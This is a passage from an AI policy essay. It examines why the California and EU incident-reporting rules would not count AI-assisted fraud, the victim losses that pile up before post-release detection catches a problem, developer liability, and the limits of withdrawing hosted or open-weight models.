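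Fraud could count only under the second, and the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model would also have to commit the theft, including theft by deception, without meaningful human oversight. AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled $893 million, which would fall short of the $1 billion threshold even if one autonomous model had caused them all in a single incident.

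Under the European Union's Code of Practice, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The list doesn't name fraud. A very large fraud might qualify as serious harm to property, but a pensioner's lost savings probably would not. The deadlines also start only when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may never happen with ordinary fraud.

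So neither set of rules will produce counts of AI-assisted fraud. This makes some sense, because individual reports are most valuable for rare events, and nobody would read thousands of separate reports on romance scams. For frequent harms, a regular total of the accounts each developer bans for fraud would be more useful. For now, the public depends on what companies choose to publish. It won't see much of the California reports either, because the law exempts them from disclosure. From January 2027, the state must produce a yearly summary of anonymized, aggregated incidents.

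### When correction is unfair or too late

Critics of learning by release can object that victims lose money before the harm is detected. In the ideal case, where a 10% rise is detected after 13 days, there would be about 78 extra complaints. At the 2025 average loss of about $40,000 per AI-related complaint, victims would lose around $3 million. If detection took a year, they would lose $89 million. Critics can also object that scam victims, unlike participants in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part.

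Liability could shift some of the cost to developers. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that AI companies should be responsible for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. Liability is also hard to apply to fraud, because a victim would have to show which model the swindler used, and most can't tell whether one was used at all. The best reply to the objection is probably that withholding a model also harms people, such as the bank customer whose $1.5 million the thief would have taken without it. That may justify releasing a model before every doubt is settled, but it doesn't make the experiment fair to the people it harms.

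A developer that has published a model's weights may learn in two weeks that fraud has risen, but it cannot filter the model's outputs, ban users or withdraw the model. The knowledge is still useful because banks and police can react. The developer could also run the model on its own servers for some months before publishing the weights. But the trial would include safeguards that users can remove after publication, so a good result would be weak evidence of what happens without them.

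After a hosted model is withdrawn, criminals still have what they learned from it. How much this matters depends on whether they need the model once or continually. The dating-app studio needed a constant supply of new messages, so it would have had to find another model as soon as it lost access. Someone who has used a model to write a working exploit can keep using the exploit until the flaw is repaired, and a laboratory plan for making a virus would stay useful even longer. Three days on the market could be enough for misuse of this kind, and suspending the model afterward would not reverse it.

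Some familiar crimes can also do their damage before anyone reacts. On January 25, 2003, a self-copying program called Slammer spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes the program had reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet, at least 75,000 of them. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many people had not installed it. Cybercrime has a long statistical record and counts as an amplified harm, but if a model helped someone launch a more destructive version of this attack, its developer would have no time to notice a trend. The 13 days apply to harms that arrive as many small, separate cases. For an attack like Slammer, the developer has to rely on what it did before the release and on how many of the flaws found in the meantime have been fixed.
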